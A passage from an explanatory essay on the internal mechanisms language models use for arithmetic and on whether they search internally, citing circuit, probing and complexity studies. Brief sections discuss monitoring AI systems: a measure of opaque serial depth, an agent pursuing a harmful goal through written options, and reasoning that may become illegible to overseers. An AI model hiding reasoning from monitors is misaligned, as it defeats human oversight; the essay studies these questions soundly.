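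The categories could also mislead, since people chose them, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron that responds to even numbers will pass the test for an even-number heuristic whether it implements a separate rule or one part of a larger calculation.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues examined the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They traced the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, and graphed how the features affect one another.

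The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, according to a summary of the work by Anthropic, the model's developer. One estimates the total, and the other computes its last digit exactly. The second path includes a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorized addition table.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to fall between 91 and 99 to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The network gets the 9 in the tens place from the estimate, so it doesn't need a separate step that carries a one. A full table of last digits has only 100 entries. With that table and an estimate that was never off by more than four, a network could add any two two-digit numbers correctly.

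Errors in this method would also follow a pattern. If the estimate was too far off, the answer would be 85 or 105 instead of 95, which is wrong by ten but has the right last digit. Many of the errors Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B were like this, though Llama may not add the same way Claude does.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence about how it adds. The graphs are also incomplete. For another circuit in the same study, Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their usual activity to change the output, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

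It is hard to say whether the Claude circuit is a bag of heuristics. Its rough estimate is a heuristic, and its table of last digits looks like memorization, but together they form a method that covers every two-digit sum.

### Numbers as positions on circles

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in other models. Some components mainly approximated the size of the answer, while others mainly computed remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. Both used Fourier features, which represent a number as a position on a circle.

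On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T, so counting up by T goes round once. With period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so a number's position gives its last digit. A circle with period 2 separates odd from even. With period 100, each number below 100 has its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise can make them hard to tell apart.

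Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 6 + 8 on the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4. On the period-100 circle, 21.6° and 28.8° add to 50.4°, which is the position of 14. The period-100 circle gives the approximate total, and the circles with shorter periods make it precise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that this is a general algorithm. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics, along with Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third. They modelled the activity for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

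a, and both cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity varies along a straight line, and the others vary around circles. Moving around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, so the researchers called the whole structure a generalized helix.

They tested the formula by replacing GPT-J's real activity for a number with the formula's version. In the most effective layer, patching in the real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and the formula's version raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The formula had no such effect when they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, so the result isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

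In GPT-J, the computation seems to go through three stages once the network has represented the two numbers:

1. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a token.

The evidence is weakest for the second stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model takes in helices for a and b and produces a helix for a + b, but not how it does this. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate that calculation in the model. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the helix method could be one of several.

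GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right, even though both numbers were below 100. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right about how it adds, a model can use a general method and still fail on about a fifth of easy sums.

### One addition module for several tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around it.

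Feucht and colleagues copied a model's internal activity from one task into another, a method called patching. When they patched activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched activity from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model output the unstated total from the months question, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers after patching, so the network represents the total rather than the month at that stage.

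Some of the model's mistakes arise after this stage, when it converts a correct total into a month. Patching revealed the correct total in 63% of the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October".

Most of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

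The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the network's activity in some direction on its group's circle, and the pushes in a group add up to an arrow that points to the position of the total. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrow points to 2 on the period-10 circle and to 0 (even) on the period-2 circle. Switching off the two period-2 neurons makes the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number with the wrong parity.

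The neurons also suggest how the network might multiply sines and cosines. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each number, which gives the sort of product that the trigonometric identity needs. On plain sums, however, both signals depend on both numbers, so this explanation fits less well.

This is stronger evidence for a general method than the helix alone, because the same neurons handle several tasks and produce a total that later layers can use in different ways. But the experiments covered only small numbers in one model. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the model towards a different total, which is why Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote.

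An independent replication suggests that the account leaves something out. Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, found the same six periods at the same layer and could steer sums towards a chosen total 60% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. But removing all the circles that the probes had found in that layer reduced accuracy on sums only from 92% to 86%. After each removal, new probes found further copies, until Yudin had removed about 36 dimensions.

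Even after Yudin removed such circles from eight layers at once, the model still got 29% of weekday questions right, twice what it would get by guessing. The work isn't peer reviewed, and Yudin reports two very different figures for how much removing circles from layer 18 alone affects weekday questions, so the exact numbers need checking. If the general result holds, the network has many backup copies of the circles and probably some other ways to add.

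Switching off the 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the circles. Both results can be right, because switching off a neuron removes everything it contributes, while removing the circles removes only the information those probes can detect.

### A carry rounded from a noisy estimate

The sums in these studies were too short to show how a network carries across many columns. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which reads one digit per token, on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from left to right, so it needs the carry into a column before it has written any of the columns to the right.

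Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates what they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is this number rounded down.

Their example is 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6.

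If the network's estimate of the carry potential is noisy, errors should occur when the true value is near a whole number. Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When the fractional part of the potential is δ, the probability of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that noise exceeds x standard deviations in one direction. The first term covers a missed carry and the second covers an extra one.

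A noise level of σ ≈ 0.05 fit the model's errors best. With that value, an error at a potential of 1.51 is practically impossible because the nearest whole number is about ten standard deviations away. The probability of an error is about 2% at 1.10 and 16% at 1.05. If the next two columns both add up to 9, the potential is 0.99 and the probability of an extra carry is 42%. Adding one more to the units column would bring the potential to exactly 1, so whether to carry depends on a difference of 0.01, which is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

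The formula fit the measured error rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Wen and colleagues also found a direction in the network's activity that seems to correspond to the carry. Pushing the activity slightly along this direction changed answers near a rounding boundary, but answers further from a boundary needed a larger push.

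This model's errors come mainly from the carry. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read a column's digit total and another to read its carry potential, then used both to build a correction method. It modestly raised accuracy on individual digits, from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a simpler version of the method, accuracy reached 96.0% when the true carry replaced the probe's estimate, but only 90.5% with the true digit total and the estimated carry.

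Most of the analysis concerns the last layer, where the network's answer is nearly determined, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't locate the full circuit. They have a good description of what the network represents just before it writes a digit, but not of how it computes that representation.

The same formula failed when Bolton and colleagues applied it to products of two two-digit numbers, with an R² of −1.74 for Qwen3.5-2B. This was a much harder test, because the carry potential can reach 17 in such products, as in 99 × 99, but stays below 3 in sums of three numbers. The formula also assumes that the model adds up the columns of a long multiplication, which the model may not do.

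The result makes it unlikely that noisy carries explain arithmetic errors in general. It doesn't refute the account of addition, since Bolton and colleagues tested only multiplication and used different models. Wrong products from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average, and wrong digits in the tens column usually had the right parity.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that this fits with Fourier features. It broadly does, but a period-2 circle gives only the parity of the whole number, which is the parity of its last digit. To get the parity of the tens digit, a network would need a circle with period 20, or separate circles for each digit like those that Levy and Geva found. Llama-3.1-8B has period-20 neurons for addition, yet its smaller relative Llama 3.2 3B doesn't preserve parity in its multiplication errors, even when the digits are spaced so that it reads them one at a time. Bolton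 and colleagues didn't look inside any of the models, so the link to Fourier features remains a guess.

### Heuristic or algorithm?

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, but probes could already read the correct answer from about layer 16. So although the neuron looks like a separate rule on its own, it may be helping to turn a total that the network has already computed into a token, as the later layers seem to do in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues didn't rule this out. But a probe can read a quantity that the network doesn't use, so the early readings don't prove that the later neurons depend on a finished total.

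Similarly, a neuron that responds to even totals could be an even-number heuristic or the period-2 part of an adder. In either case, switching it off should make answers with the wrong parity more likely. Nikankin and colleagues accept the findings about Fourier features but regard those features as part of a larger collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the collection as an algorithm. To some extent, the two groups are describing the same neurons at different levels of detail.

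A better test is whether the parts produce one total that the rest of the network uses. A bag of heuristics need not represent the total at any stage before the output. The patching between months and sums suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has such a stage for small numbers. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the heuristic account, in which the right answer emerges only when the heuristics' outputs are combined at the end. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because much of the addition still worked after Yudin removed the circles.

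The noisy carry is also hard to classify because it has features of both an algorithm and a heuristic. Estimating the carry potential and rounding it down is a single procedure that applies to numbers of any length, so it isn't a bag of heuristics. But if the estimate has limited precision, the procedure can't always be right, and so counts as a heuristic, because a long run of columns that each add up to 9 can bring the potential arbitrarily close to a whole number. Asking whether the network uses a heuristic or an algorithm excludes the possibility that it uses a general but unreliable procedure.

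It is fairly well established that, on short sums, the open models rely on a small share of their neurons, mostly in the middle and later MLPs, to work out different aspects of the answer in parallel. None of these studies found a model using the schoolbook method within a forward pass, finishing one column before starting the next. Premise 2 is therefore partly right about the mechanism, since the models don't seem to have a procedure that guarantees the right answer. But patterned errors don't prove that the rules are separate, as the noisy carry in Qwen3-4B illustrates.

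None of these circuit studies traced a misalignment from the input to the wrong answer, so the cause of this error remains unknown. Apart from the work on Qwen, the studies used numbers of at most three digits, while Bie and colleagues counted misalignments in numbers of up to 100 digits and in models whose internals outsiders can't examine.

None of these studies found a step that proposes several totals, checks them, and keeps the best. A network does pick the most likely token at the end, but it does this for every word it writes, so counting that as search would mean that every language model searches. The evidence supports the narrow claim that these models add without searching, whether they use separate rules, circular representations of numbers, or a rounded estimate.

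## What a single pass can compute, and what written steps and tools change

A network might get a sum wrong only because it lacks the capacity to compute it in a single forward pass. If so, we can learn little from such errors about how the network handles problems within its capacity. The simplest version of this explanation is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, too few for a sum with many columns. Complexity theory counts against that version, because even long sums need very few sequential steps.

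### Adding in a fixed number of steps

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit of simple logic gates. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard result about transformers with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers whose precision grows only slowly with input length. Anything such a transformer computes in one pass belongs to a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. The gates can take any number of inputs. They are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

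A circuit can find all the carries in an addition at once, even though a carry can travel the whole length of a number. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry and the answer starts with 4. The circuit can add up every column, check every pair of columns against this rule, combine the results, and then add in the carries. Two 100-digit numbers have about 5,000 pairs of columns, but the circuit checks them all at the same time, so it takes the same number of sequential steps as for three-digit numbers.

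Multiplication is also in TC0. A circuit can multiply every pair of digits at once, and majority gates, which in effect count, let it add up the partial products in a fixed number of steps. If the precision of the network's internal numbers doesn't grow with the input, a pass falls into AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. AC0 includes addition, because the carry rule doesn't need majority gates, but not multiplication of arbitrarily long numbers.

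TC0 is only an upper limit on what a single pass can compute, so a transformer may not be able to do every task in the class. But Bie and colleagues note that transformers can in principle add exactly, so the errors in addition don't come from a lack of expressive power, meaning what the architecture could compute with the best possible weights.

Narrower limits might still explain the errors. Networks have limited precision, so a carry estimated with a little noise will sometimes round the wrong way. Arithmetic also has to share the layers with other work. In GPT-J, only about five of the 28 layers seem to compute the total. Training may also fail to find good weights even when they exist.

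### A method that ordinary training misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) report direct evidence for a failure of training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, they trained small networks from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got about 1% of the products right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

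The researchers trained another two-layer network on examples that at first included the working, which showed each partial product and a running total. After each round of training, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

The successful network's first layer combines pairs of digits, one from each number, and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, its second layer collects the stored products needed for that column. The ordinary network never learned to do this. It learned to produce the three lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, but not the four in between.

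Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network to also represent each column's total, including the carry. It reached 99% accuracy without being trained on any written steps.

Two layers are therefore enough to hold a good method for this task, yet ordinary training didn't find it even with twelve. Someone who tested only the ordinary networks could have wrongly concluded that the architecture can't multiply. The result is limited, though, because the networks wrote the units digit first, which let them work out each carry before they needed it, whereas commercial models usually write the highest digit first. Ordinary training also doesn't always fail this badly, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95%.

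Researchers also disagree about why training fails. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to combine information from distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to the format instead. Multiplication seems to need distant information when the digits are in a single line, but on a two-dimensional grid of digit products it needs only repeated local steps, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. A fixed stack of layers can repeat a step only a limited number of times, so this result is more informative about format than about what a single pass can compute.

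The format of numbers affects how well language models do arithmetic, too. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, turned each number into a single token built from the bits a computer would use to store it. With this encoding, small language models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

He and colleagues found another method that training fails to produce. They trained small transformers to follow a series of moves and report the final state, which was always one of 60. In the easiest version, the state works like the position of a dial with 60 marks, so the network only has to total the moves. In a harder version, the state works like the position of a five-mark dial combined with the orientation of a tetrahedron, which can be rotated into 12 orientations. A shallow circuit can solve both. With 128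 moves and no written steps, the trained networks solved the easiest version perfectly but scored 25% on the harder one. A network would get this score if it worked out everything that depends on how often each move occurs, ignored the order, and guessed the rest.

These cases undermine the idea that a model's errors show what it can compute in a single pass. But they offer little support for internal search, because training could fail to find a good search procedure in the same way.

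### Carries from further to the right

Language models write totals from the left, so they have to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that they do this by looking only one column ahead. For the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model would look at the tens column, which adds up to 9. That column carries only if the units carry into it, so a model that doesn't look at the units has to guess between 3 and 4.

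The problem gets worse with more numbers to add, because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the carry into the tens column can be anything from 0 to 3. If the tens digits add up to 28, the total with the carry could be anywhere from 28 to 31, so the column might carry 2 or 3. Looking one column ahead settles the carry for 18 of the 19 possible digit sums with two numbers, but for only 28 of 37 with four and 10 of 91 with ten. Baeumel and colleagues assumed that all digit sums are equally common, and that a model picks at random between two carries when the digit sum doesn't settle which is right. They predicted that the model would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers, 87.8% with four and 55.5% with ten.

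They compared these predictions with results from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both read one digit per token. With two numbers, the models got between 94.6% and 98.0% of first digits right, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a worked example. Accuracy fell roughly as predicted when the models had to add more numbers. Without a worked example, Mistral got the whole sum right 93% of the time with two numbers and 20% of the time with five.

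Baeumel and colleagues also wrote sets of 100 sums for different kinds of carry. When one column was enough to determine the carry, both models got at least 99% of the first digits right. When the tens column added up to 9, the models got between 71% and 86% right.

This is good evidence that carries from further away are difficult, but the claim that models look exactly one column ahead seems too strong. A model that did so would have to guess whenever the next column added up to 9, and would get only 50% of those cases right. The prediction of 97.4% accuracy is too high for such a model, because column totals are not equally common. Two random digits add up to 9 about one time in ten, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. The models beat that in three of the four tests, so they are probably getting some information from the units, as they would if they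 used a noisy estimate of the carry like the one proposed for Qwen3-4B.

The probing results are compatible with this. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the first digit, probes could read the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues take this to mean that the models don't use the units column at that point. But the units column affects the first digit only through a carry, and a network can compute whether there is a carry without computing the answer's units digit.

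Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as one token, got the first digit right in all 200 of the ambiguous three-digit sums. Its accuracy dropped sharply only on six-digit sums in which a carry started in the tens column and had to pass through the hundreds into the token being written. So the network can handle a chain of carries when it has to produce all the affected digits at once. Its failure when the same kind of chain crosses between tokens is hard to explain by depth. Training might explain it, because a network writing only the higher digits rarely has to account for a carry that starts two columns further down.

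All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead and whether the short lookahead is specific to arithmetic. It would be evidence against unwritten planning if it affected everything a model writes, but not if it affected only carries.

### Why depth matters more for search

Many searches have no shortcut like the one for carries. To find out where a plan leads, a planner has to work out the result of the first action, then apply the second action to that result, and so on. A wide enough network could follow several plans in parallel, but extra width does not shorten the sequence of steps within each plan.

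He and colleagues' hardest puzzle isolates this difficulty. Its 60 states correspond to the orientations of a dodecahedron, and each move is a rotation. The order of the rotations matters in a way that no known shallow circuit can handle. If a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is right, no shallow circuit can do better than guessing on long enough sequences.

Transformers that wrote down the orientation after each rotation solved every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced those written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Networks trained to answer without written steps could follow only the beginning of a long sequence:

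| Layers | Rotations followed correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Despite this limit, if eight layers can follow 110 rotations, a language model with dozens of layers has enough depth, in principle, for a short search. But these small networks did nothing else, and their training supplied the correct orientation after every move. A language model also uses its layers for many other tasks, and its training text rarely includes the intermediate states of a search.

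Limited depth therefore can't explain errors in addition, but it is a good reason to doubt that a single pass carries out a long search in which each step depends on the last. That doubt would be just as reasonable if language models added perfectly. It applies only to long searches, so a network might still compare a few options a few steps ahead.

This limit matters to people who want to monitor AI systems. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adapts a measure from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written reasoning. Redwood proposes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

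Some changes to the architecture could increase that amount, such as feeding a hidden list of numbers back into the network instead of a written token. He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of these hidden steps would still leave the network a shallow circuit. That argument wouldn't apply if the number of steps could grow with the problem. Filler tokens, which are the same whatever the problem, don't add depth either. They give the network more positions to compute at, but not a longer sequence of steps.

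### Mathematics without the written steps

To measure how much language models depend on written reasoning, He and colleagues let four open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) reason normally, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made them answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved no problems without written reasoning on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, a drop of 82 points on the 2024 edition and 69 on the 2025 edition.

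Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without written steps, but removing the steps lowered scores by about the same amount regardless of model size. These scores could understate or overstate what one pass can compute. The models had learned to reason in writing before answering, so they might do better if developers trained them to answer immediately. But MATH problems have been public for years, and a model may remember some of the answers.

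Other evidence also suggests that depth isn't what limits these models. He and colleagues described the rotation puzzle to Qwen3 models in words, with a table showing where each rotation leads. Without written reasoning, none of the models scored above 3%, even with four rotations. They did equally badly on the version that works like a 60-position dial, which requires only addition. A two-layer network trained for the task can follow about eight rotations, and Qwen3-32B has far more layers, so its failure on four must have another cause, such as having to use an unfamiliar table. Scores without written reasoning measure what a network has learned to do in one pass, and the theoretical limit may be much higher.

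Written steps matter on harder problems. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 2024 AIME problems, the model got 13% right. It got 33% right with half the reasoning and 60% with three quarters. The correct answer had appeared in the retained text in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, respectively. If the model had found the answer before it began to write, cutting the text should have lowered its score less. This is some evidence against the idea that the model solves AIME problems by hidden search before writing its reasoning.

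The order of the text also matters. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them all, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

Basic arithmetic shows a similar divide. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight frontier models from 2025 on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that did little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition, but on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, none of them scored above 60% on a scale that roughly measures the share of leading digits a model gets right before its first mistake. Models that reasoned at length did better, but they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. The prompts forbade calculators,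 although Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used one anyway.

Kreitner and colleagues also explain why multiplication should be harder than addition for a network that represents numbers as positions on circles. To add, the network only has to turn each circle separately. For multiplication, they prove that finding the product's position on even one circle requires enough of each number's positions to identify that number completely. Addition may be about as easy as arithmetic gets for these networks, and a network could do well on the shorter sums they used but still make errors in very long ones.

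### When a calculator does the sum

The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better because it usually calculated the total with a short Python script. Bie and colleagues found that its remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. When it miscopied a total, an exact algorithm had already produced the right answer, but someone who saw only the final digits might conclude that the system adds by rules of thumb.

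Tools also affect what a network learns. Training adjusts the weights to improve the result, so if a script supplies the total, getting better at addition internally doesn't help. Kreitner and colleagues call tools and written reasoning "crutches" that prevent models from developing numerical skills of their own. Training the same model with and without tools and comparing its circuits would be a fair test. If the argument is right, a network that can't add exactly may have had little training pressure to learn how. Its arithmetic errors would then be poor evidence about abilities that no tool provides.

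Anyone who excuses a model's arithmetic errors because it has a calculator should also expect it to do less internal search. A model that can list options in writing, reject the bad ones and give the hardest problems to a program has less to gain from searching within a single pass. Written steps are also good for long searches, which are what a single pass does worst.

A calculator can completely replace a network's internal adder, but a network that reasons in writing must still choose what to write next. Even a little unwritten lookahead might help it choose well. Writing also takes time and money, which gives developers a reason to train models to write less. Such training can move work inside the network. When Bai and colleagues trained a network to multiply, deleting its written steps forced it to do the same job without them.

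He and colleagues prove that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens. Pressure to write less could therefore encourage short searches, or searches that compare options in parallel, but it could not make a long serial search fit into a single pass.

### What "the model" refers to

People arguing about arithmetic and search often switch, without saying so, between claims about a single pass, the model with written reasoning, and the whole system, including any tools.

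An error that a model makes in a single pass, with written steps, or with a tool need not occur in the other two settings. A model might be unable to multiply two four-digit numbers in a single pass, but get the product right when it writes out the steps, and never get it wrong with a calculator. If a model copies a total incorrectly, that error is not evidence about how it adds in a single pass.

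The evidence on arithmetic comes from all three. The circuit studies looked at single passes, while Raju and Netrapalli's noise experiments used models that reasoned in writing. The error counts for models without code are harder to classify, since some of those models may have reasoned in writing before answering.

Search can also take place in a single pass, in written steps or in a tool. The claim that language models have no general-purpose internal search concerns only the network itself, so the most relevant errors are those it makes without writing out its steps. Many of the long sums people cite may not meet that condition.

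The safety concern extends beyond search within a single pass. An AI agent that wrote out its options and chose the one that best served a harmful goal would be dangerous even if none of its passes searched internally. People would have a better chance of noticing, because they could read the options. But that depends on the written reasoning staying legible, and the proofs that a model needs written steps for serial tasks don't require those steps to be understandable to humans.

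## Whether an internal search would be used for arithmetic

Premise 3 is that a model with general-purpose internal search would apply it to arithmetic. A model could have this ability and not use it for arithmetic, because it may have a better method. Search is worthwhile when candidates are easy to produce and checking one takes much less work than computing the answer directly. Candidates for a sum are easy to produce, since any number will do, but checking one exactly takes about as much work as adding.

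### What it costs to check a sum

To add 347 and 286 directly, a system works through three columns with two carries and gets 633. A search would instead generate possible totals and test each one. The obvious exact test is to subtract 286 from the candidate total and check whether 347 is left, which again takes three columns of work, with borrows instead of carries. The sum of two three-digit numbers can be anything from 200 to 1,998, which gives 1,799 candidates. A search that started at 200 and counted up would reach 633 on its 434th test, and each test would take about as much work as adding the numbers directly.

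A proposed total makes a sum easier to check because it shows where the carries must be. If the total is 633 and the hundreds digits being added are 3 and 2, the tens must have carried, because 3 + 2 is only 5. A network could therefore check every column at once, comparing each one only with its neighbour. But it would still have to process every column, and a shallow circuit can find all the carries at once without a proposed total, so a network gains little by guessing first.

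Casting out nines is a traditional test that seems to require less computation. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, and repeats this until only one digit is left. The result is the remainder after dividing by 9, with 9 standing for a remainder of 0. For 347, the digits add up to 14, which becomes 5. For 286, they add up to 16, which becomes 7. Since 5 + 7 = 12, which becomes 3, the correct sum of 347 and 286 must also reduce to 3.

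The right answer, 633, passes because its digits add up to 12, which reduces to 3. The wrong answer 623 fails because its digits add up to 11, which reduces to 2. But 642 also reduces to 3, so it passes even though it is wrong. Any total that is off by a multiple of 9 passes, and 200 of the 1,799 candidates pass.

Picking one total out of 1,799 takes about 10.8 bits of optimization, and this test provides only about 3.2 of them. A rough estimate of the total could provide the rest if it was never off by more than four, because only one number in that range would have the right remainder. But a network with a good estimate and a remainder can compute the answer directly, without searching. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do this when it combines a rough total with an exact last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10.

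Casting out nines may be more useful for proofreading a finished answer. It always catches a lone close carry error, which changes the total by a power of ten and so never by a multiple of 9. It never catches a pure misalignment, because shifting a number to the left multiplies it by a power of ten, which doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9. For example, the misaligned answer to 555555 + 123456 was 5679006, which reduces to 6, as does the correct total, 679011.

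A network that had learned this check could therefore avoid many close carry errors but still misalign numbers. No circuit study described so far found a network using it. The circles in Llama-3.1-8B have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which gives a number's remainder after division by 9.

### Arithmetic that suits search better

Factoring, by contrast, can be done by search. To find the two prime factors of 8,633, someone could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

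This gap becomes enormous for large numbers. In the 1990s, about 600 volunteers spent six months factoring a 129-digit number. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) reported factoring a 240-digit number, the first new record since 2009. An ordinary computer can check such a result almost instantly by multiplying the factors.

Long division is in between, because it involves a small search inside a fixed procedure. To divide 1,978 by 23, a pupil has to guess how many times 23 goes into 197. Nine is too many, since 9 × 23 is 207, so the pupil tries eight. The Game of 24 is closer to factoring, because there are many ways to combine four numbers but checking a proposed solution takes only three operations.

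Errors on these tasks are therefore more relevant to search than errors in addition. But a network's capacity is limited, so failure to factor a 240-digit number in one forward pass would not be evidence against search. A better test would use problems with a few candidates that the network can easily evaluate individually.

### Models that can add but don't notice a wrong sum

Premise 3 might hold in a weaker form. Even if a network doesn't add by searching, it should be able to reject a wrong total if it has a general way to evaluate candidates. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small open models could do this.

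The researchers wrote word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and had the models judge whether each solution was valid. Every problem added two single-digit numbers with a two-digit total. Some flawed solutions had a wrong number in only one place, while others repeated it, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The researchers paired each flawed solution with a correct one and gave credit only when the model judged both correctly, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

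| Model | Pairs right when only the equation was wrong | Pairs right when the equation and answer had the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models got every sum right when they completed the equation themselves. They could work out that 5 + 8 is 13, yet they usually failed to reject 16 as the answer when a solution used it twice. The model specialized in mathematics was best at spotting a mismatch but worst at spotting a repeated error.

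Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this behaviour to what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits in the equation match those in the final answer. To test them, they recorded these heads' activity on a prompt where only the equation was wrong, scaled it up about threefold, and patched it into a prompt with a repeated error. Patching six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B made it much better at detecting repeated errors. The models had been relying on whether the two numbers agreed, which takes little computation to check but doesn't show whether either number is right.

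The correct total generally appeared too late to help. Probes could read it reliably only in the higher layers, after the comparison. Information moves only upward in a forward pass, so the middle layers couldn't use the total, even at later tokens. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, and the model still spotted errors in the equation alone about as well as before.

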